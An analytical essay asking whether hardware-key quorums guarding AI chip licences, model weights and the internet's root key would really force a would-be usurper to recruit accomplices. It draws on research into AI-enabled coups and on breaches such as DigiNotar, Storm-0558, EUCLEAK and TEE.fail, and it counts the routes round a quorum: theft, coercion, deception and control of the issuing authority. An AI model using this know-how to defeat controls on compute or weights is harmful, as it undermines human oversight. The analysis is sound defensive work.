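# Hardware keys and AI chip licences: can they be seized without recruiting their keepers?

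## What hardware keys do, and how to count the people needed to defeat them

A hardware key is a secret number locked inside a physical device. Organisations use these devices to control who can give certain orders to a machine. Payment systems and digital identity schemes commonly rely on them, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*. For example, seven people might each carry a card for a device that works only when any three of them insert their cards in person. Some proposals for preventing a would-be dictator from controlling powerful AI depend on arrangements like this.

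Someone who wants to misuse the device may not have to win over three people, even though the safe appears to require it. Soldiers who surround the building could take the safe and the device without persuading anyone, and if they came at the right time, they would also have three frightened people carrying the cards. Whether the safe still stops them depends on what is in the box, where the cards are, and who can issue new ones.

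### From the request to the machine

Suppose an operator wants a rack of computers to run for another month, and the computers run only with signed permission. (A chip licence, a signed message that lets an AI chip run for a set time or amount of computation, would work similarly.) The operator types out the permission, but without a signature it is useless because anybody could have typed it.

A message gets its authority from a signature, a number computed from the message and a private key. Each private key has a matching public key, which is used to check its signatures. If even one character of the message changes, the signature no longer fits. The public key can be given to everyone because, if the key is long enough, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from it.

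The private key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses the key on request without revealing it. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, the US standards institute's glossary entry, describes a device that both safeguards keys and does the cryptographic processing. Because the device does the processing, it can receive a message and return a signature without the key leaving it. The HSMs that guard the root key of the internet's naming system can also destroy the key if they detect tampering, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains, and they never connect to a network.

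To stop just anyone from using it to sign things, an HSM requires tokens, small objects such as smart cards whose possession helps to authorise an action. Each token usually has a PIN, so that someone who finds a lost card can't use it. The people who carry the cards are custodians. The number who must act together is the quorum, written m-of-n, so this safe has a 3-of-7 quorum, as does the internet's root key, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. A careful buyer wants the quorum to cover more than signing. ICANN (2024), the body that coordinates internet names, wanted its next HSM to support a quorum for configuration and backups too. One person who can rewrite the settings or copy the backup doesn't need the other custodians.

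After three cards are inserted and their PINs entered, the hardware security module (HSM) produces a signature, which the operator carries back to the computers. Each computer has a trust root, the public key that its maker or owner set it to accept. If the signature matches that key, the computer runs.

That last check is arithmetic, and it establishes that somebody used the private key on this message. Nobody can tell from the signature whether three people wanted the message signed or one person forced the signing at gunpoint.

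A quorum can also be built by splitting the key itself. In the safe above, the HSM holds the whole key and the cards only unlock it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a scheme in which each custodian instead holds a piece of the key. For a quorum of three, the scheme uses a curve q(x) = D + ax + bx², where D is the key and a and b are random, and gives each custodian one point on it. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore D. With only two points, exactly one curve fits for every possible value of D, so two custodians who pool their pieces learn nothing about the key. This holds exactly because the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. The signing device rebuilds the key from any three executives' cards, signs, and destroys its copy. The device holds no secret between signings, so someone who seizes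 it then without the cards does not get the key.

From this Shamir concludes that a dishonest executive "must have at least two accomplices" to forge a signature. Most people assume the same about hardware keys, but the algebra doesn't support it. The proof shows that two pieces are useless and three are enough. It doesn't cover how someone obtains the third piece, which could be stolen rather than supplied by an accomplice.

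In a 1975 survey of computer protection, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that if different people hold the two keys to a lock, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank deposit boxes and the rule that a nuclear weapon fires only if two people both give the correct command. The claim covers only single failures, so it doesn't apply to a usurper who can threaten both keyholders at the same time.

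### Why the number of willing people matters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains why accomplices matter. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and a workforce to keep the economy running, which spreads power whether the ruler likes it or not. AI that surpasses top human experts could remove that dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A company chief could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a handful of people could keep the best capabilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves. The report considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely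 to seize power.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. A coup plotter with perhaps a tenth of the forces can therefore succeed if the rest come to believe that the outcome is settled, which is why plotters have long captured radio stations. Still, a tenth of an army is a lot of people, any of whom might refuse or talk. A leader who dismantles a democracy from within also needs helpers, and Davidson points out that they have standards of their own, so the leader has to keep giving them justifications they can accept.

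If AI removes the need for helpers, a safeguard might restore it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, tries to do this through the model's character. It says Claude should regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed, and should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Forethought also proposes rules that require human approval. For example, several people would have to give permission before anyone uses a model without guardrails, and several senior officials would have to give approval before large groups of military AI systems act.

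Hardware keys are an obvious way to help enforce rules of that kind. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to power. It replies that some are hard for one person to remove, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would never start if the opportunity weren't already there. The second reply is a decent argument for almost any lock, including one that a determined person could break alone, but it doesn't show that the lock forces anyone to find accomplices, which is what a quorum is meant to do.

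### Five routes to a key

In recruitment, the route the designers have in mind, the usurper persuades or pays the keepers to help knowingly. In theft, the usurper takes the device, the cards and PINs, or a copy of the key without involving the keepers. In coercion, the usurper forces the keepers to act or reveal what they remember.

A less visible method is to control the issuing authority, which is the company, regulator or group of states whose private key signs the licences or credentials. Whoever runs it may be able to order a signature, dismiss the custodians or give new cards to friends. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change them, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. For a president, that chain may end at a statute the president can suspend.

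Deceived keyholders can willingly help a plot without being recruited to it. They may sign something else at what they think is a routine session, or accept an unlawful order as a lawful one. Singh's account of coups suggests how this might happen in a crisis, since a custodian who hears on the radio that the new government is in place may honestly think it is now the one to obey.

Theft, coercion and control of the authority all count as seizure, because each lets someone use the key without its keepers' willing help. They can still require other willing people, such as burglars to steal the key.

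### The count

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives a method that needs only a small change. Its example is also a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation in advance. To learn the combination, the attacker can, for example, bribe or threaten the owner. The attacker pays only for the cheapest step when any one of several would do, and for all of them when every step is necessary. In the paper's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If paying the owner more raises the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring thugs for $60,000.

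Now count people instead of dollars. For each route, count everyone who must knowingly go along for the whole plan to work, including thieves, guards who look away and technicians who run the equipment. Take the route with the smallest total. Then subtract the number the usurper would have needed if the safeguard had never existed:

additional recruits = (smallest total over the five routes) − (total without the safeguard)

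That difference measures the safeguard's value as a way of making accomplices necessary. Unlike a dollar, the same person can be used twice. A guard already in the plot who also opens the safe room adds nothing to the count, and neither do people who will carry out the usurper's orders anyway.

This is why the number of people needed to defeat a hardware key depends on who is making the attempt. Shamir describes a variant in which the company president holds three pieces of the key, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president can sign alone, but an ordinary executive still needs help.

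This example adds some invented details to the 3-of-7 safe. An AI company houses the safe and employs the two guards on duty and the technician who runs the HSM. A regulator chose the custodians, who keep their cards at home, and any two members of the regulator's board can issue new cards. The guards and the technician will go along with any session that three custodians with valid cards attend. The example also assumes that a thief could get three cards and their PINs, that coercion takes one enforcer per custodian, and that the technician could show the custodians one message and feed the HSM another. The company head already has a loyal technician in the plot, and the two guards will look away when the company head tells them to. The head of state has police and agencies that obey. Each figure is the number of people the plotters must win over beyond those in the original plot.

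| Route | Outsider | Company head | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 3 custodians | 3 custodians | 3 custodians |
| Theft | 4: thief, 2 guards, technician | 1: thief | 0 |
| Coercion | 3 enforcers | 3 enforcers | 0 |
| Control of the issuing authority | 2 board members | 2 board members | 2 willing replacements |
| Deception | 1: technician | 0 | 0: custodians accept a decree |
| Smallest | 1 | 0 | 0 |

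The quorum is three, but no attacker in the table needs to recruit three people. Suppose the designers counter the technician's trick by giving every custodian a separate, trustworthy screen that displays the message. The outsider must then recruit two people and the company head one, while the head of state still needs none. The most obvious improvement, raising the quorum from three to five, resembles what Schneier said of longer encryption keys, that they are like putting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs right into it. It would change nothing in the bottom row.

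The zeros in the last column may be too low, because they assume that police will raid a custodian's home on request, and formal authority over the police doesn't guarantee that. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes American soldiers as strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution. A president who wanted their help with a coup would have to win them over, so each of them belongs in the count. "Under the usurper's command" has to mean people who would in fact obey this order. Where officers would refuse, keeping the keys in a safe may give considerable protection even against a head of state, though much of that protection would come from the officers' refusal.

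AI, by contrast, could lower the count. Forethought worried that machines could take over the jobs of soldiers and officials, and they could also take over those of burglars and technicians. If an AI system can find the flaw in the HSM's software, or a robot can guard the door, the attacker no longer needs people for those jobs. The count under "recruitment" stays at three custodians however good the AI gets, but it matters only if recruitment is the easiest route left.

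## Stealing a key, or using it where it sits

A thief can steal a key from a hardware security module (HSM) by copying it out of the device or by taking the whole device. But the thief usually wants only a signature, and can get one by leaving the HSM in its rack and sending it a message to sign. This hardly looks like theft, because nothing is missing afterwards.

Someone who copies the private key can sign anything, anywhere, until machines stop accepting the matching public key, and the owner may never notice. Someone who steals the device still needs its cards and PINs, and the owner will probably notice that it is missing. Someone who controls the device in place loses access once the owner removes them from the network, but the signatures it has already made remain valid. If nothing limited the licence dates, one evening's access to a device that signs chip licences could produce enough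 licences to cover years of use.

### What the FIPS levels promise

An HSM's casing is mostly there to prevent copying. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to get into, for example with a strong case and hard resin around the chips. With tamper response, sensors detect the attempt and the device erases its keys. NIST grades both in FIPS 140-3 (2019), the US government's standard for devices that do cryptography. It has four levels, which look roughly like this:

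| Level | What protects the key from someone who opens the device | Who can give the device orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond parts of ordinary industrial quality | Anyone, as the standard requires no login |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show afterwards that somebody got in | Anyone who logs in to an approved role |
| 3 | A strong case, and circuits that erase the keys when a cover or door opens | Named individuals |
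| 4 | Sensors on every side that erase the keys, plus protection against abnormal heat and voltage | Named individuals with two kinds of proof, such as a card and a PIN |

A thief who opens a Level 4 device should find no keys, even with hours to work on it. The levels matter less if the thief takes the device unopened and has the cards, because it then works as it did for its owner. The number of cards it needs and where they are kept therefore matter more than the resin.

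Once a legitimate user logs in, the levels no longer help against someone who commands the device in place. The rating covers the HSM but not the server that sends it messages. If a forged message arrives from the right server while the key is switched on, even a device with the highest rating will sign it.

### DigiNotar's locked room

This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch issuing authority for the web. When a browser opens a bank's site, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Browsers come with a list of trust roots, and because DigiNotar's was on the list, most browsers would accept a certificate it issued for any site, including Google.

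DigiNotar kept its certificate servers and its HSM in a room that opened only to a hand scan and a PIN, behind an outer room with its own doors. To activate a private key, an authorised employee put a smart card into the HSM and typed another PIN. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) described these controls after the security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in. But an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), noted strong indications that the servers in the room were accessible from the company's management network. One username and password opened all of them, and the password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

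The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through public web servers running outdated software and reached the secure part of the network on 1 July. The intruder first tried to make certificates a day later and succeeded on 10 July. By 20 July the intruder had made at least 531, in the names of Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad, among others. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. It couldn't determine how many more certificates existed, because the servers stored their own logs and the intruder had used full administrator rights to tamper with them.

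No one found evidence that DigiNotar's private keys ever left the hardware security module (HSM). The keys had to be activated with a card and a PIN, but some were always active because DigiNotar's servers automatically signed regular lists of revoked certificates. Those active keys could also sign fraudulent certificates. Someone had already inserted the card and typed the PIN, so the intruder didn't need that person's help.

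One set of DigiNotar's keys seems to have stayed out of the intruder's reach. DigiNotar had a separate server for certificates used in card payments in shops. The intruder compromised it like the others and installed a password-cracking tool on it, but DigiNotar told Fox-IT that the smart card for its keys had been in a vault the whole time. For that reason, Hoogstraaten and colleagues made these certificates the only exception to their conclusion that nothing issued by the compromised servers could be trusted.

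The evidence for the exception isn't strong. DigiNotar had no records of when employees had activated its other keys, and the HSM lost its logs every time someone turned it off. Still, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as we're likely to get from a real intrusion, because the network and the intruder were the same and the main known difference is that somebody would have had to fetch a card.

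### How the forgeries came to light

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates its servers issued with the orders in its office records, but the test had not been working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, they found certificates that nobody had ordered. DigiNotar revoked the ones it could find and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month its staff thought they had contained the problem.

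DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file. In August somebody used the certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, which probably exposed their email and passwords. Browsers can check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and many did. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. It returned "good" for any certificate that DigiNotar hadn't revoked, even if the company had no record of issuing it. The estimate of about 300,000 affected users is based on these addresses and is very rough, since people can share an address or use several.

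On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google help forum. For Google's own sites, Chrome made an extra check that didn't rely on DigiNotar, so it rejected the certificate even though the signature was valid. Four days later, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed its server's rule so that the server rejected every certificate missing from the company's records.

By then browser makers were dropping DigiNotar altogether. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for permanently removing the company from Firefox. DigiNotar had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although several were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many there were, and people were already using them in attacks. After a breach at Comodo, another issuer, earlier that year, Mozilla had blocked only the false certificates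 because Comodo had reported the breach immediately.

Removing DigiNotar took more than one attempt. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued under a Dutch government programme, because the government's response team had judged them safe. Mozilla ended the exemption after the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assessment. Deleting the trust root also left a gap, since a browser might still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had vouched for the company. Mozilla (2011) announced in a security advisory that Firefox would now explicitly reject those certificates. Microsoft removed DigiNotar from the trust list that Windows uses, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

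A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. The Dutch tax administration was still using some DigiNotar certificates after November, with extra precautions.

This case is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a hijacked issuer for long, but rather encouraging for anyone who needs it for only a few weeks. The intruder's last known forgery dates from 20 July, and the last traces of the intruder in the network date from 24 July. Nearly all of the damage came afterwards, from a signature that had taken a moment to make and would have been valid for two years.

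### Secrets taken from the issuer

DigiNotar's intruder had to use the keys where they were. In the same year, other intruders copied secrets from RSA, the company behind the SecurID tokens that governments, contractors and banks used to log in. A SecurID token uses a secret called a seed to compute the six-digit number it displays, which changes about once a minute. RSA had a database of these seeds, so each token's secret was also stored on a computer elsewhere.

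In an open letter in March 2011, RSA disclosed that an "extremely sophisticated" attack had extracted information from its systems, but it said little about what the attackers had taken. Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* suggested that they had reached the seed database, and explained that someone with a token's seed could work out its number at any given time. An attacker would still have to find out which token the victim carried, and RSA said it had shipped about 40 million tokens.

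Attackers evidently managed this at RSA. Its Australian director said they had used what they took against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to iTnews' *RSA token replacement highest downunder after breach*. RSA's chief, Art Coviello, then wrote a letter, printed in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*, offering new tokens to customers with concentrated groups of users who were mostly protecting company networks and intellectual property. RSA offered customers who used the tokens to protect large numbers of consumers help with a different kind of login check.

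About 10% of SecurID customers worldwide replaced their tokens, according to iTnews. If those customers held a tenth of all the tokens shipped, they replaced about four million. The real figure could be well above or below that, because one customer might have had twenty tokens and another a hundred thousand.

The RSA theft is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on people guarding small objects. Seven custodians could wear their cards around their necks, and one intrusion at the manufacturer could still expose the secrets on all seven if the company had kept copies.

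The best-documented theft of a signing key is more recent. Microsoft's login system gives each user a signed digital pass, which the mail servers accept in place of a password. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email with passes it had signed itself with a stolen key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, investigated the intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reported that the group had ties to the Chinese government and had got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

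The Board could explain why the key was so powerful. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for ageing keys. Separately, a software flaw made the mail servers for businesses and governments accept passes signed with the consumer key. Together, these mistakes let anyone holding the key open practically any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

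The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key, the group began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is decent evidence that the stolen key had stopped working.

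The Board couldn't establish how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. Nine months later it was still investigating them. In September 2023 Microsoft had said publicly that the group had probably found the key during an earlier break-in, in a file saved when a computer crashed. But it had no evidence that such a file ever contained the key. Microsoft told the Board in November that the statement was inaccurate and corrected it publicly the following March.

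The group did break into Microsoft's network in 2021, through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought. Microsoft suspects that this break-in is connected to the stolen key, but has produced no specific evidence.

In *Microsoft's Compromised Private Key*, the security newsletter Feisty Duck asked why Microsoft hadn't protected such a sensitive key with an HSM. An HSM would have made the key far harder to copy, but it might not have kept the group out of the mailboxes. DigiNotar had HSMs, and its intruder used the keys without copying them.

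The Board also says that industry links Storm-0558 to the 2011 RSA theft. It describes that theft more plainly than RSA did at the time, saying that the intruders stole the secret keys that generate the tokens' codes. If the link is right, the same people have spent more than a decade targeting companies that issue credentials, which makes sense because one successful theft there can give access to many other systems.

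### With the device on the bench

All of these intruders worked over a network. Researchers have also tested what someone can do with the hardware in their hands.

In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab copied a private key from a YubiKey, a widely used login token. He needed the token for a few minutes, equipment worth about €11,000, and roughly a day of computing afterwards. The weakness was in software from the chip maker Infineon, and it had gone undetected for about 14 years and through some 80 security certifications. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, rated the problem moderate and said an attacker would need physical possession of the token, specialised equipment and some knowledge of the victim's accounts. Owners can't update the software on tokens they already have, so the older ones stay vulnerable. Yubico's small HSM had the same flaw.

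Those conditions would rule out most criminals, but they aren't much of an obstacle to someone plotting to take over a government, who could afford the equipment and might well have the custodian's luggage searched at an airport. Copying a token is also less likely to be reported than stealing one, because the custodian gets the token back and has no reason to suspect anything.

*TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes an attack on confidential computing, which lets customers run a program on somebody else's server while hiding their data from the server's owner. The processor encrypts the memory and signs a statement about which software it is running, so that a remote customer knows it's safe to send secrets. With physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment, the researchers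 obtained the keys that sign these statements on current Intel processors. They could then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and undermine Nvidia's equivalent for AI chips, which relies partly on the processor's statement.

Intel and AMD replied that the protections aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That's reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if it's the data centre's owner, who can send a technician to work on the server.

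### How AI companies guard model weights

An AI company's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief can copy them or use them where they are, as with a key.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives staff time to notice a theft and stop it. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes similar measures, with several people approving access to the storage and controls on outgoing traffic.

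Hardware has a larger role in a confidential computing design that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in 2025. The weights stay encrypted until a key service releases the key, which it does only after a server shows, with a signed statement from its processor, that it's running approved software. Such services commonly keep their own keys in HSMs. *TEE.fail* showed how to forge these signed statements, so the design still needs people to control who gets near the servers.

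Most of this protects against copying. Anthropic said that its 2025 standard wasn't meant to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance by compromising insiders. A company head who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to copy the weights, since the company already runs it. Two-person approval could get in the way, but it adds two people to the number the head must recruit only if the head can't choose the approvers or get someone to log in as them.

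### Whose help the thieves needed

None of these sources identifies a keeper who knowingly helped.

| Case | What the attackers got | Keepers who had to help knowingly |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Use of keys inside the HSM | 0 |
| RSA SecurID | Copies of token secrets | 0 known |
| Storm-0558 | A copy of a signing key | 0 known, but the theft is unexplained |
| EUCLEAK | A copy of a key in a token | 0, if the thief can borrow the token |
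| TEE.fail | Copies of keys that vouch for a server | 0 for the server's owner |

The zeros don't count the attackers themselves. Hoogstraaten and colleagues were careful not to say whether DigiNotar's intruder was one person or several, and nobody has published a headcount for the other two intrusions. An outside usurper without hacking skills would have to recruit at least one person who had them, while a head of state with a loyal hacking agency may need nobody new. The Microsoft figure could also be wrong, because when the Board finished its work, Microsoft was still investigating several hypotheses, including an insider.

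DigiNotar's card in the vault is the only safeguard in these cases that looks as if it might have forced an intruder to find a helper, and even there the intruder might have been able to wait instead. Fox-IT pointed out that a compromised server could hold its forged requests until an employee activated the key for ordinary work. The employee would have fetched the card and typed the PIN without knowing that the HSM would also sign the forged requests.

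## Splitting a key among custodians: the internet's root key

DigiNotar's payment keys seem to have survived because using them would have required someone to fetch a card. The internet's root key has the same protection, but every signature requires three people and three cards. A usurper would have no obvious reason to want this key, but its quorum is very well documented because ICANN publishes the rules, scripts and videos of its use.

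### What the root key signs

When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. The search starts from the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .org. Forged answers could send people to fake sites, so the owners of domain names can sign their records, and many resolvers check the signatures.

Each level of the naming system authenticates the keys of the level below. The root has no level above it, as Cloudflare's *Root Signing Ceremony* points out, so a resolver must have the root's public key installed from the start. That public key is the trust root, and ICANN guards the matching private key.

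About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony where it uses the private key to sign the keys that the company Verisign will use for three months to sign the root zone's contents each day. IANA is the arm of ICANN that runs the root key, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows almost no other use of the key. Each signature can be valid for at most 21 days and, outside emergencies, can't expire more than 180 days ahead. These limits make a stolen signature of little use, but someone who stole the key could sign with any dates.

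### What is in the building

ICANN keeps copies of the key at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each facility has its own seven custodians, called crypto officers, and three of them must take part to activate a hardware security module (HSM). IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from Chile, Mauritius, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, among other countries. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign can be a crypto officer.

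Seven more outsiders, the recovery key share holders, each have a piece of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild the key, as in Shamir's scheme.

The officers bring keys that open safe-deposit boxes. The cards that activate the HSMs are already in those boxes, which are kept in a safe, and a second safe holds the HSMs and a laptop. The policy requires each facility to store everything needed to activate its HSMs. It also sets the same PIN for all the cards and prints it, so the PIN adds no protection.

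| What someone would need | Where it is | Who normally provides it |
|---|---|---|
| An HSM that holds the root key | In a safe at each facility | The person with the safe's combination |
| Three of seven smart cards | In boxes inside another safe at the same facility | The person with that safe's combination, and three officers with box keys |
| The PIN | In a public document | Nobody |
| *To restore a backup:* five of seven shares | With the share holders | Five share holders |

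The five-of-seven quorum doesn't add to the protection the three-of-seven quorum provides. Someone who stole only an encrypted backup would need five share holders. But the backups are in the same safe as an HSM with a usable copy of the key, so anyone who can open that safe would do better to go after three cards.

The officers aren't strictly necessary either. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) says that when the officers can't come, staff should postpone the ceremony if possible. If the current signatures would expire first, staff may drill the boxes open, filming the work and producing signed statements about it. If time allows, the officers can instead send their box keys by courier. If neither building is usable, staff can make a new root key somewhere else. The issuing authority holds that power, and no quorum of officers controls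 it.

### Drilling and surrogates

Kolkman, an officer at Culpeper, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017). They stayed that way until 11 February 2020, when staff at El Segundo tried to replace the locks on the safes a day before a ceremony. One of the old locks accepted its combination but wouldn't open.

A locksmith drilled through the lock. The work took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off defences inside the lock, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by the head of IANA. The job did not require exotic skills. Drilling is the manufacturer's own remedy, and the tools and instructions are readily available, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers waiting for the ceremony. Three officers delayed their flights, and the ceremony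 took place on 15 February.

Someone would probably notice a burglar making noise for twenty hours, and the burglar would still have another safe and three boxes to open. A government whose police have closed the street could finish the job in a weekend. It would need a locksmith and someone who could run the equipment, but it wouldn't need any of the crypto officers.

The next ceremony was due at Culpeper in April, but the pandemic stopped most of the officers from travelling. In March, Davies told a mailing list of network operators that ICANN was planning a ceremony with about six staff and no officers in the room. To get the three officers' cards they needed, staff would either open the boxes with keys sent by the officers or drill them. Davies added that the facilities had been built with staff-only ceremonies in mind. Myasoedov (2020) replied that accessing the cards without the officers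 present "will shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

ICANN went ahead, with its board's approval and a revised rulebook. It moved the ceremony to El Segundo. Four of the seven officers had sent their credentials there to four staff members, who stood in for them. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The officers watched on a private video call and could interrupt, and the public could watch a live stream. Staff signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again before February 2021.

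Drilling the boxes wouldn't have been new. As Davies noted, staff had already drilled two boxes that belonged to officers who had resigned.

There's no sign that any of this was improper, and four officers agreed to it. Three officers normally have to be there, but this episode showed that staff can use the root key with no outsiders in the room, and that the organisation that runs the building can arrange this. An officer on a video call can object but can't take the card back. If ICANN's leadership wanted to misuse the key, it would need about six employees to go along with it, or to believe that the emergency was real.

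### The designers' reply

ICANN wouldn't regard this as a flaw. Davies said in his presentation that the design is meant mainly to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it detects unauthorised access. The policy likewise calls *undetected* theft, tampering or use "completely unacceptable". The cards and backups are in numbered, tamper-evident bags, and everyone at a ceremony follows a published script. A serving officer who wrote for APNIC described the job as acting as a witness.

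If the officers are mainly witnesses, it matters much less that staff can drill the box, since nobody can drill it and put it back unnoticed. This is a good reply when the threat is a spy. DigiNotar's forgeries did most of their damage during the weeks when the company told no one, and a public ceremony makes that kind of secrecy harder.

It's much weaker against someone who doesn't mind being seen, such as a usurper who has surrounded the building. The outcome then depends on whether anyone is still free to replace the key, and how soon the replacement would make the stolen one useless. Detection can also be slow. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) says staff would discover the permanent loss of the key by the next ceremony at which they need it. That is normally about three months away, but after April 2020 it was about ten months.

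### How long a replacement takes

ICANN has just finished switching to a new root key, for only the second time since 2010. The switch shows roughly how long a planned replacement takes. The dates are from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Staff generate the new key |
| 17 July 2024 | Staff copy it to the other facility |
| 11 January 2025 | ICANN publishes the public key in the root zone |
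| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update themselves should start to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | ICANN is due to revoke the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | Staff are due to delete the old private key |

The switch came about two and a half years after staff made the key and 21 months after they published it. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, explain that staff had made an earlier replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the maker of their HSMs was ending support and the key would have outlived the hardware.

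Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, although there were reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known large outages, only scattered failures in mail servers and a home router.

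The router makers had plenty of notice. Niiranen (*ASUS missed the key*, 2026) tested a year-old ASUS router the day after the switch. Its latest official software, released at the end of August 2026, still trusted only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded but its pictures didn't, because they come from addresses the router now rejected. Volunteers who make an unofficial version of the router's software had added the new key in February.

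ICANN completed the switch in October 2026, but a stolen copy of the old key would work until ICANN revokes that key in January 2027, because resolvers that have the old key still accept it. If a thief had copied it on the day staff made its replacement, and nobody had noticed, the copy would have worked for more than two and a half years.

In an emergency ICANN would move much faster. Its plan allows 48 hours to make and publish an interim key, then requires at least 30 days' notice before Verisign switches to a new key. Staff must also hold a proper ceremony within 90 days. Any resolver that hasn't added the new key by the time of the switch stops working. Wessels and Arends found that most resolvers that report which keys they trust had added the latest one about 30 days after publication, but the share took some 500 days to pass 95%. ICANN would therefore have to choose between leaving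 a stolen key in use and cutting off part of the internet. In 2017, when no key had been stolen, it postponed its first switch by a year because resolvers' reports were confusing and some operators didn't seem ready.

A resolver that updates automatically starts trusting a new key after seeing it for 30 days under a signature from the current one. If somebody has stolen the current key, the resolver will accept the thief's signature just as it would ICANN's. If ICANN has lost every copy of the current key, it can't sign its revocation, and operators have to install the new key by hand.

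About 3.5% of the resolvers that report which root keys they trust still list the 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. This does no harm if staff destroyed every copy of the private key, as the policy requires. If a thief had a copy, those resolvers might still accept signatures made with it.

A spare key would help. IANA now intends to publish each new key about two years before using it, so that an early switch would disrupt fewer resolvers. The 2024 key could have served as a spare from February 2025. Once ICANN revokes the old key in January 2027, there will be no spare until at least 30 April, when staff are due to make the next key. If the spare is kept in the same building as the current key, a raid could take both, a problem Davies called "fate sharing". The 2024 key, while it was a spare, was kept in the same two facilities as the key it was meant to replace.

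### What a larger quorum buys

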